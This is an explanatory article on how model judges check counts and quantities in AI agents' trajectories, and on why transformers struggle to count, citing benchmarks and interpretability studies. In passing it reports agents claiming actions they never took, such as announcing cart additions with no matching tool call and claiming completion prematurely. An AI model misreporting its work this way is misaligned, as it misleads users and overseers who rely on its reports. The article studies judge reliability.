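# How model judges verify counts and quantities in the multi-step work of AI agents

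## What a judge must establish when a task contains a number

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or calling tools like a search function. Each run leaves a record called the trajectory, which *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as the interleaved sequence of the agent's actions, its reasoning and the states it met, usually screenshots. A judge is a second model that reads the task and the trajectory and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. Many papers call the judge a verifier.

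Hand-written programs used to do most of this checking, and they still do some of it. But Sun and colleagues point out that such programs cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot run on stored trajectories whose live environment is gone. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *SeekJudge* that each application needs its own parser, which stops working when the application changes version. People can also label trajectories, but this is slow. Labeling the 1,019 trajectories in *OSReward* took roughly 800 hours.

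So a model increasingly gives the verdict, which often also serves as the reward, the score a run receives when an agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). For instance, in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave the instruction and the final screenshot of each run to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The model answered 1 for done or 0 for not done, and that answer was the raw reward.

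Suppose an office manager asks an agent to put seven notebooks in a cart, fill in a delivery form that has fourteen fields, and message each of twelve suppliers. Each part contains a quantity requirement, meaning that it specifies a number (the notebooks), a complete set (the fields) or a number of repetitions (the messages). A judge must check rather different things for each part, even though the three look alike.

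### Exactly, at least, all

"Seven notebooks" ordinarily means exactly seven. A judge that checks only whether the cart holds at least seven applies a weaker test, and the results can differ widely. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, scored simulated shopping trips both ways. Their "exact-cart success" requires the target items at the target quantities and nothing else. Their "goal achievement" requires only $C[p] \ge q$ for every target product $p$, where $C[p]$ is the number of units in the cart and $q$ the number wanted. The best of eight agents reached 66% on goal achievement, while none got above 57% on exact carts. In one run, the agent found everything the customer wanted, but only about a third of the units in its final cart belonged there. The cart held 28 distinct products for a list of 15,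 including nine units of an item when the customer wanted one.

Extras are easy for a judge to miss because no written requirement mentions them. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have the judge check each run against a rubric, a written list of requirements, but they found that a rubric cannot list in advance all the ways a task might go wrong. They therefore check the trajectory separately for unrequested side effects, such as additional cart items, which almost always make the outcome a failure. *OpenApps* (2025) criticises benchmarks that check only for one specific change. Its own code compares the complete application state (what the software has stored, whether or not a screenshot shows it) with a target state, so an eighth notebook fails the run.

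The delivery form is a case of "all", and here the instruction may contain no number. "Fill in the form" leaves the judge to discover that there are fourteen fields, and perhaps that one of them, an apartment number, does not apply to this address. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built 100 tasks with this structure. The agent must process $N$ items, say receipts or exam papers, and $N$ is however many items the user supplied. They write the workflow as

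$$M = \{m_{pre}, m_1, m_2, \dots, m_N, m_{post}\},$$

that is, some preparation, the same subtask $N$ times over, and a closing action. In one run an agent had five supporting files to enter into an insurance form. It entered two and went on to compose the closing email. That trajectory has a plausible beginning, middle and end, and a judge can only reject it by knowing that there were five files. "All" is also lopsided: one empty field is enough to reject the run, whereas acceptance requires a correct decision about every field.

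### Totals in the final state, events in the history

When a task asks for a certain number of notebooks, the judge must establish how many are in the cart at the end. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) scores shopping tasks by comparing the final items and quantities with a set of acceptable end states, so mistakes that the agent corrects before the end don't affect the score. If the task asks for seven notebooks and the agent adds nine, then removes two, it passes. A judge that counted clicks on "Add to cart" would get nine and wrongly reject the run.

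Even when the screen shows a total, a judge must decide what counts as one item. Chen and colleagues convert equivalent packages into units, so a pack of five notebooks and two single notebooks count as seven. But they apply a minimum capacity to each container separately, so two half-litre bottles do not satisfy a request for a bottle that holds at least a litre.

The supplier messages are events. If the agent writes through the contact form on each supplier's website, the form may clear after every submission, and no final screen lists the twelve messages together. The number then exists only in the history. (An email program with a "Sent" folder would turn the same requirement back into something the final state can settle, so the distinction depends on the software as much as on the wording of the task.)

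Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde worked out which questions a judge can answer from each kind of record. A judge that knows the target can tell from the final cart whether the contents are right and, if not, whether an item is missing or extra. It cannot tell from the cart how the agent progressed along the way, or whether the agent performed an action it announced. In one of their runs, an agent told the customer it had added a cap and a beanie, but the tool log up to that point contained no matching call.

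An agent's clicks, like its claims, can be unreliable evidence of what it accomplished. *DevicesWorld* (2026) attributes a class of premature completion claims to agents that confuse an issued action or a plausible-looking interface with a result that actually exists. If a website rejects a click on "Send" because the phone number is missing, no message is sent, so a judge counting messages has to check what happened after each click.

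### The general form

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, studied questions about an agent's past, such as how often it took a certain action, and gave them a form that fits quantity requirements well. In slightly simplified notation, the true answer is

$$y = g(S), \qquad S = \{\, i \in \text{scope} : \phi(i) \text{ is true} \,\}.$$

The scope is the range of steps or items that the question covers. The condition $\phi$ determines which of them belong to the set $S$, and the operation $g$ counts, lists, groups, or orders its members. For the suppliers, the scope is the whole run, $\phi$ is "this step delivered a message to a supplier on the list", and $g$ counts distinct suppliers, because an agent that sends twelve messages to eleven suppliers has missed one. For the form, $g$ lists the filled fields. For the cart, $g$ adds up the quantities, since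 seven notebooks may occupy a single row. The judge then compares $y$ with the required number.

A verdict can go wrong at any of these points, and real cases exist for most of them. The scope "between Step 6 and Step 9" is ambiguous because it may or may not include the end steps. When Yang and colleagues had a model spell out the scope and condition of each question while a program did the counting, the model's plan included both end steps and the reference answer did not. Conditions also went wrong. A text filter for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10", and a judge looking for "Supplier 1" among twelve numbered suppliers could make the same mistake. When a question was about commands that create, replace or insert text, 21 of 36 plans also counted the command for viewing a file.

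Access means that the judge receives all the evidence a count depends on. The judge that Sumyk and Kosovan used receives only the last screenshot, which may be enough to check a cart total but cannot be enough to check twelve messages on twelve websites. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that receives only the goal and the agent's final answer with one that receives every thought, tool call and observation. If the agent answers "I have messaged all twelve suppliers," the first judge has no other evidence that the agent sent twelve messages.

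Aggregation means combining the evidence into a total, with each relevant item counted once. It can fail even when the judge has all the evidence. When Yang and colleagues showed a language model, Qwen3-32B, all 150 steps of a history, it miscounted five of eight types of action. Aggregation gets harder as the aggregation load grows, meaning the number of separate items or events that the answer combines. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 100% at 14 events to 80% at 53. The way language models are built contributes to this difficulty. Screenshots can also cause double counting. When an agent scrolls through a long form, field eight may appear at the bottom of one image and again at the top of the next.

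A judge can get $y$ right and still return the wrong verdict. It may treat a request for exactly seven notebooks as a minimum and accept eight, or it may use the wrong required number. Rosset and colleagues found that rubrics written by language models often contain "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated. The required number can also change during the run. In some *EgoUseBench* tasks, the user changes the quantity in a follow-up message. This makes a previously correct cart incorrect, so the judge must use the latest number.

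It matters which of these failures occurred, because the remedies differ. More screenshots help with access and do nothing about drawer 10.

### Why a count forgives so little

Many criteria tolerate small errors, but one that requires an exact count does not. Rosset and colleagues tell their judge to assume that a user will forgive a price of $5.95 being reported as $6. Similarly, a judge that slightly misreads one supplier message can still decide correctly whether the messages were polite on the whole.

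Say a judge must decide for each of 20 candidate items whether it belongs in $S$, and each decision is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 decisions are right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

At the same rate, the judge has about a 75% chance of getting all fourteen fields right and a 78% chance of getting all twelve suppliers right. A judge that looks nearly perfect on single items therefore gets the full set wrong about a quarter of the time.

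Real judges will often violate the calculation's assumptions that every item has the same error rate and that errors are independent. A faint checkbox is surely harder to read than a line of large type. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a judge that misunderstands what a filled field looks like will misjudge many fields in the same run. This concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. However the errors depend on one another, if each of the 20 decisions is right 98% of the time, the chance that all are right must lie between 60%, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, and 98%, if they always fall together. The figure of 67% is near the bottom of this range.

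The 67% is also the chance of getting the *set* right. A judge can get the total right by luck, for example by missing one supplier and counting another twice, which still gives twelve. If ten of the 20 candidates belong in the set and ten do not, errors that cancel out in this way raise the chance of a correct total only slightly, from 67% to about 70%. They don't help when the judge has to name the fields or suppliers.

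Not every miscount changes the verdict. If the agent messaged nine suppliers and the judge counts ten, the judge still correctly rejects the run when the task required more than ten. A miscount is more likely to change the verdict when the agent misses the required number by one or two, which can easily happen when it repeats a subtask many times. The strongest agent in *OS-Marathon* filled 68% of individual fields correctly and completed 51% of subtasks, but only 11.5% of whole tasks. The agent's errors compound in the same way as a judge's, and they mean that a judge of such work will see many runs that are mostly right.

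### Measuring the judge

A false acceptance is a verdict of success on a run that failed, and its rate among failed runs is the false positive rate. A false rejection is a verdict of failure on a run that succeeded, and its rate among successful runs is the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. Here is an invented judge on 100 runs, with human labels as the truth:

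| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false positive rate is 15/60, or 25%. The false negative rate is 4/40, or 10%, and precision is 36/51, about 71%. Sun and colleagues report the complements of the two error rates, as success recall (here 90%) and fail recall (here 75%).

The judge agrees with the labels on 81 runs of 100. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

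$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge gave out its acceptances and rejections at random. In the example $p_e = 0.51 \times 0.40 + 0.49 \times 0.60 = 0.498$, so $\kappa \approx 0.62$. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For a sense of scale, two human annotators who labelled the same 106 web runs for Rosset and colleagues agreed with each other on the outcome at a kappa of between 0.53 and 0.57.

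Accuracy can make a useless judge look good. On the hard portion of *OSReward*, where about 70% of the runs are failures, the best judge scored 69.7%. A program that rejected every run would have done as well, with a kappa of 0. Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the agent as well as the judge. If the judge in the table evaluated a weak agent that succeeds in one run out of ten, with both error rates unchanged, its precision would drop from 71% to about 29%.

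Sumyk and Kosovan argue that when a judge's verdict serves as reward, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, because rewarding a failed run reinforces whatever the agent did in it, while false rejections mainly make reward rarer and learning slower.

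## Why transformers lack a dependable counter

Counting supplier messages in a log takes very little machinery. Start at zero, go through the log in order, and add one at every message that reached a supplier on the list. For items that arrive one at a time, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, write the rule as

$$z_0 = 0, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + x_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the running total after item $i$ and $x_i$ is what that item adds, here 1 for a relevant message and 0 for anything else. Every relevant item has the same weight wherever it stands in the log. Each total also depends on the one before it, so counting this way takes as many updates in a row as there are items.

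Recurrent neural networks, an older type, read one item at a time and update an internal state that they carry on to the next item. That state can hold a count, though the network still has to learn to keep one. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) describes a 1999 experiment in which 8 of 50 recurrent networks learned to recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, and could then handle longer strings.

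Most current language models are transformers, which have no such loop. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. A vision-language model adds vectors for small patches of the image. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions at once. Attention gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

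A model with 28 layers therefore does 28 rounds of work before the first token of its answer, whether the list has five items or five hundred. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits a transformer's internal state to a fixed number of counting steps. But a total need not come from adding items one at a time, since attention covers the whole list at once and might sum it in a single step.

Attention computes an average rather than a sum, so it gives the proportion of each item in a list directly, but not the count. In the list "notebook, pen, pen", one item in three is a notebook, and this is still true if the list is written twice. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a layer with no information about position gives the same output for both lists, although one has twice as many notebooks. Real models do have information about position,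 and a model that has both the proportion and the length of the list can multiply them to get the count, but this is an extra step.

### Counting a list in one pass

Yehudai and colleagues worked out how large a transformer must be to count exactly. In their basic task, the model receives a list of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $m$ tokens and must output how often the last token occurs. One layer is enough if the embedding dimension $d$ is at least $m$.

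Suppose the vocabulary is "notebook", "pen" and "stapler", with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the list "notebook, stapler, pen, notebook, notebook", attention with equal weights gives the average (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Multiplying by the list's length, five, gives the histogram (3, 1, 1), and the feed-forward block only has to pick out the entry for notebooks. This works for lists of any length.

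Now let $d = 2$. "Notebook" can be (1, 0) and "pen" (0, 1), but there is no third direction at right angles to both, so "stapler" has to overlap with at least one of them. Let it be (0.6, 0.8). The same list now adds up to (3.6, 1.8). The natural way to read off the notebooks is to take the dot product with the notebook embedding, and this gives 3.6, because each stapler passes for 0.6 of a notebook. Three notebooks and five staplers would give 6. A cleverer reading of the sum can't always help, since five staplers add up to (3, 4) and so do three notebooks and four pens. (Here the lengths of the lists would give them away, but with a larger vocabulary lists of equal length can collide too.)

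Yehudai and colleagues prove that once $m \ge 2d$, the error of the histogram method on some lists grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, whatever the embeddings, because some pair of embeddings must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. With 100 dimensions, if a list has 50 copies of each word in such a pair, the method miscounts by at least $50/\sqrt{199} \approx 3.5$.

Real vocabularies far exceed the embedding dimension. Qwen3-8B, which Garcia (2026) examined in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, has about 152,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. But at that size the guaranteed overlap is only about 0.011, so it would take about 45 copies of the wrong word to shift a rounded count by one. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why a model miscounts eleven words, although real embeddings probably overlap more than this minimum.

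A transformer can get around the overlap by having the last token attend only to copies of itself. With $c$ copies, each gets a weight of $1/c$, and the feed-forward block has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. This is easy for small counts but gets harder as the weights get closer together. The 1/3 and 1/4 weights differ by 0.083, while 1/19 and 1/20 differ by less than 0.003. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of the block must grow in proportion to $n$ to distinguish such values, but a trained model's width is fixed.

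Finding how often the most frequent element occurs is harder still, because the model has to keep a tally for every token at once. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ attention heads (attention computations that run side by side) and $p$ bits of precision per number, they prove

$$d\,h\,p \ \ge\ \Omega(\min\{m, n\}),$$

where $\Omega$ means that the left side must grow at least in proportion to what is in the brackets. The proof turns on duplicates. Suppose that the first half of a log names the suppliers an agent messaged in the morning and the second half those it messaged in the afternoon, with no repeats within either half. The highest frequency is 2 if some supplier got two messages and 1 otherwise. Two people who each hold one half of the log must exchange a number of bits proportional to $n$ to find out which it is. In a one-layer transformer, everything that reaches the answer from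 the first half has to fit into what attention passes on, which is on the order of $dhp$ bits. A judge faces the same question when an agent sends twelve messages and may have written to one supplier twice.

This bound, too, rules out little at realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads and 16-bit numbers, $dhp$ is about two million, far more than a dozen suppliers would require. The bound also applies only to single-layer models. For deeper models, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network must become more sensitive to small differences between embeddings as $m$ and $n$ grow, and they argue that this makes exact counting very hard to learn.

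Their training experiments are closer to the practical problem. Small transformers that had learned to count in lists of up to 50 tokens failed as soon as the lists got longer. Their performance also declined as the vocabulary grew, and adding layers and heads only delayed this. Four pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters were also tested, and had to answer with a number straight away. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew from 5 to 30 entries, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training leaned more on code, mathematics or logic, declined far less. So counting ability depends a good deal on training, not just on what the architecture can represent.

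### The counter that forms anyway

Trained transformers form something like a running total, though a fragile one. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) copied the internal vectors of a single list item over those of a placeholder item in a minimal prompt that asked how many items there were. The model's answer shows what number the vectors encode. In Qwen2.5 7B, the third "apple" in a row gives the answer 3, and the ninth still gives 9 with a probability of 0.84. When they copied the vectors of the last items in one list over those of the first items in another, the count in the second list tended to continue from the first list's total.

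This counter needs more layers to reach higher numbers. The number 1 becomes readable at about layer 5 of 28, and the number 9 only at about layer 16. A plausible reason is that each position can read the previous position's tally only from a lower layer, so a longer chain of additions needs more layers. Hasani and colleagues conclude that depth limits how high a model can count this way.

The counter also depends on cues that an agent's log may lack. The model stores much of the count in the vectors of the commas between items. Replacing every comma's vectors with those of the first comma reduced performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.75 for lists of one repeated word and by 0.97 for lists of different words. The counter can also restart partway through a list. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the final count for apples is four rather than six, although a single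 item in between does not reset it. If the same happens in longer records, a judge would tend to undercount messages that the agent sent in batches with other work in between.

Counts from images are noisier. In a picture with five shapes, the vectors around the fourth one produce the answer 5 more often than 4. But when Hasani and colleagues drew lines that divided each image into four regions, accuracy on 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. With step-by-step reasoning in text and no lines, accuracy reached only 15.3%.

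### Tokenization explains letters better than lists

Tokenization is a common explanation for counting errors. A model receives "strawberry" as a few multi-letter pieces, and the embedding of "str" does not explicitly show that it contains one r, so the model can only learn this from its training data.

There is good evidence that tokenization makes letters harder to count. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini count the a's in strings of a's and b's. The tokenizer merges two to four letters of a plain string into one token, but gives each letter its own token when the letters are separated by quotation marks and commas. When the model wrote out its counting steps, separate tokens raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8% on strings of 10 to 20 letters, and from 2.0% to 56.1% on strings of 30 to 40. Every error on the longer plain strings was an undercount, which is consistent with the model missing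 letters inside a token. But when the model had to answer at once, separate tokens raised accuracy on the longer strings only from 6.4% to 7.9%, so tokenization can't have been the only obstacle.

A judge usually counts whole items, such as cart rows, fields and messages, rather than letters, and tokenization explains errors in those counts poorly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to count the items in the same 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the extra tokens should have made them harder to count if tokenization were the cause.

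| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical error on common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Mostly too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number when the true count is odd |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | The same |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | The same |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Almost always too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number when the true count is odd |
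| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | A few mid-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 |

Random strings also differ more from one another than common words do, which may make them easier to tell apart, so this result does not rule out every explanation based on the input. It does show that more tokens per item need not make counting harder. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, removed tokenization as a factor by using lists in which every word is one token. For "apple" repeated ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Adding commas between the words corrected the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's.

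The last column of the table shows that models fail in different ways, which is evidence against a single input bottleneck shared by all of them. Qwen 2.5 32B got every list of ten common words right but only 5% of the lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. This error is especially harmful for the office manager's request. If the agent has messaged eleven of the twelve suppliers, a judge that makes this error counts twelve and accepts the run. The error persisted when Ait Hou and colleagues presented the items as arguments for a software tool. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well make different errors. An error pattern measured on one judge is a poor guide to the errors of another, even within a family. Gemma 2 9B, for example, does not share the larger Gemma 2 model's preference for even numbers.

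### A right count inside a wrong answer

Researchers can also look for the count inside the model, usually with a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector, or one such sum for each possible answer, using weights fitted on examples whose true count is known. If the probe predicts the count on new examples, the vector contains information about the count.

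Ait Hou and colleagues fitted probes to the models' internal vectors at the position where they produce their answer. On lists that the models had answered wrongly, the probes recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes fitted on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common count would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. Probes for the models' wrong answers were right only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to recover from these vectors than the error.

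In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), Llama, Qwen and Gemma models counted how often a letter appeared in a word, with 1, 2 or 3 as the possible answers. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemma and Qwen mostly answered 1 regardless of the word. Yet probes at the end of the word found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers lowered the probability of the correct answer, with the final attention heads reducing it by about 9 percentage points and the final feed-forward block by about 8. Instruction-tuned models and larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. For vision-language models, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that probes for the true count stop improving in earlier layers, while probes for the model's own answer do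 best near the last ones.

Venkatesh traced the error in Llama-3.2-1B to the feed-forward block of layer 14 of 16. Converting the internal vector to a number before and after that block shows that the leading candidate changes from 12 to 8. Two other results make it less clear that the block is overwriting a correct count. The candidate before the block is 12 whether the list has 8 words or 15. And when Venkatesh switched the block off, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 or 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, a similar intervention moved the answers towards the true count and made some of them correct.

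Garcia proposes a geometric explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the direction that encodes the count is almost at right angles to the directions from which the model reads off digits, so the count has little influence on which digit the model outputs. Retraining only the digit directions raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among nine digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Adapting the attention weights instead raised accuracy on free answers from 7.2% to 83.1%, which suggests that part of the problem arises earlier in the model.

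Fixes of this kind do not carry over well from one model to another. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward block, which corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version. In Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake, the change corrected only 5.5%. Even in Qwen 32B, it corrected 84 answers but broke 182 that had been right.

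### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the count from a model's internal vectors, but not that the model uses that information. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) could read the running number of each record in a text quite accurately from the vectors of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. But when they pushed the vectors along the direction the probe had found, in a test of only ten prompts per model, the answers did not reliably go up or down. Experiments in which copying vectors changes the answer, like those of Hasani and colleagues, are stronger evidence that the model uses a counter.

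A probe may also pick up something that correlates with the count, such as prompt length, which rises with the number of items in a list of short common words. Venkatesh fitted each probe on 13 prompts that differed only in how often one word was repeated, so length alone would be enough to predict the count. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out. Length would be a poor guide to the number of messages in a trajectory, where one step may take up a line and the next a page. Garcia did vary the length of the text and the number of distracting words, but that probe used an average over the positions of the words to be counted. Garcia had therefore already found the items, which is a large part of a judge's job.

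The quantity a probe finds may not extend to larger numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average prediction stayed at about 10.

The strongest evidence that models do not hold a finished count comes from a task that more closely resembles a trajectory. Xue and colleagues showed seven models one letter per conversational turn, usually 40 in all, then asked which of two letters had occurred more often. Direct answers were about as accurate as uninformed guesses and depended disproportionately on the last few letters. A running total should have given every letter equal influence. A judge with this bias would give the end of a run more weight than the middle, where most of the supplier messages may be. When the models were told after each of ten games whether they had been right, they became more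 confident and their answers got worse.

These results don't necessarily contradict the probes. A model can apparently form a usable count of a compact list with regular separators and then fail to report it, but it may never form the count when the items arrive over many turns. A judge that reads a long trajectory is closer to the second case, so it would be unwise to assume that it has already formed the right count and only needs to report it.

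### Writing the total down

Written steps offer a way around the missing loop. Suppose the model writes the current total after each item. That text then becomes part of its input, and the next step can start from it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as

$$h_{t-1} \;\Rightarrow\; (o_1, \dots, o_k) \;\Rightarrow\; h_t,$$

where $h$ is the internal state and the $o$'s are the tokens that the model writes. The text does the work of the recurrent connection, and the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers. Under ideal assumptions, which include unlimited room to write and no mistakes along the way, a transformer can then count as far as it likes.

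Internal measurements fit this account. Shan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B answers directly, its attention spreads over all the records at once, and its internal states for neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart. A simple classifier identified a record's position in the sequence from the internal state there only 46% of the time. When the model lists the records first, its attention moves to the next record before each entry, and the same kind of classifier is right 98% of the time. In the task with one letter per turn, models that reasoned in writing went back over the letters and counted them again in text, which gave every letter nearly equal influence.

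For the bracketed lists, instructing the models to list the items before giving the number removed nearly all the errors. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B all reached at least 97% accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items. Actually going through the items seems to matter, because without that instruction R1-Distill-Qwen 32B still gave even numbers more often, even though it reasons before it answers.

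The ideal assumptions fail in practice. When Yehudai and colleagues had the small Gemma 2 2B count step by step, it sometimes inserted items that were not in the list, and at other times wrote a short program and made up its output. Errors at single steps also compound, as they do when a judge decides field by field, and they are more likely when the text to search is longer. Shan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-E4B, using written reasoning, counted five records correctly every time in passages of about 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time in passages of 20,000.

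## How far current models count, and what written reasoning adds

Most of the models that researchers have searched for an internal counter are small, and many are more than a year old. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models, including some of the largest commercial ones, on one of the simplest possible counting tasks.

The prompt contains a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asks how many times "a" occurs. The model must reply with a single integer, without using tools. Testing starts with one item and usually adds one at a time. The model gets one attempt at each length, and only an exact answer is correct. The total depends on every item and can't be read from any one of them. Dai and Fan hypothesize that long tasks often make the same demand, for instance when a conclusion depends on every result so far. They do not claim that a model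 that counts badly must be a bad agent.

### Where the count breaks down

A model's first mistake is a poor measure of how far it can count. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model made a mistake and then gave a correct answer at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models with reasoning on and off.) They therefore use the whole record. Suppose a model has answered at lengths 1 to $n$. For each possible cut $k$, let $c_1$ be the number of correct answers up to the cut and $c_2$ the number after it. The shares of correct answers on the two sides are $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the log-likelihood of the record is

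$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2).$$

The counting capacity is the $k$ that makes this largest, provided that $p_1 > \tfrac12 > p_2$. It is therefore the length of the longest sequence of identical items that the model counts correctly more than half the time. Without the condition on $p_1$ and $p_2$, the method might put the boundary where accuracy drops from 100% to 95%. Dai and Fan also require two rates to fit better than one by more than $\ln n$, so that one or two stray errors do not create a boundary.

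The median capacity is 50 items and the highest is 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The table lists some of the models measured both ways.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
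| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 28 |

The measurements run to about August 2026, so they leave out the newest models, which may not count any better. Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 620 items, but its successor, Opus 4.7, could count only 158. The median rose from 35 items for models released in 2023 (there were only four) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew about 80-fold to a million tokens.

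Accuracy falls abruptly as the number of items grows. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. Accuracy typically drops from 80% to 20% over a range equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. Repeated scans of one model mostly agree to within a few percent, but a single scan can differ from the others by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models in the table mean little.

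Beyond the boundary, many answers are wrong by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and its last digit was usually right. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the hundred was already missing before it wrote the answer. The model reasons before it answers, so the error may have occurred in that reasoning. Other wrong answers fall on a few round numbers, whatever the true count.

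Capacity also depends on the sequence's format. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, 42 separated by spaces and only 19 separated by section signs (§). When Dai and Fan tried 11 formats on 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity and format alone for 6%. The rest came from noise and from formats affecting some models more than others. So a model that counts well in one format will usually count well in another, but there are large exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 370 with commas to 42 with section signs. The number of tokens per item explains almost none of the variation between formats.

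Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they mixed the target items with other items and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts far below what the same models managed with identical items. A judge with a counting capacity of 50 may therefore still fail to pick out and count twelve messages in a log.

They also looked for the count inside these six models. For sequences within a model's capacity, a linear probe in the early layers recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and did worse in the last layer. Beyond that capacity, no layer held the exact count. As the true count rose, the probe's estimate from the early layers still rose, though more slowly, while its estimate from the last layer fell. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models can form a count and fail to report it, but it also shows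 that the internal count is limited.

Changing the count that the probe reads at the last position of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. Changing it at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, shifted the answer in three of the six models. Dai and Fan also copied the vectors of the last eight to twelve items from one sequence into another, much as Hasani and colleagues had. When more items followed, gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the first sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. At least in these models, the running count seems to be stored at the item positions and to reach the final position late.

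### Why reasoning does not help with identical items

Many models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. Dai and Fan had 77 such pairs in which the setting actually turned reasoning off. Turning it on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens. Half of the pairs changed by between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven pairs and fell by more than a third in two.

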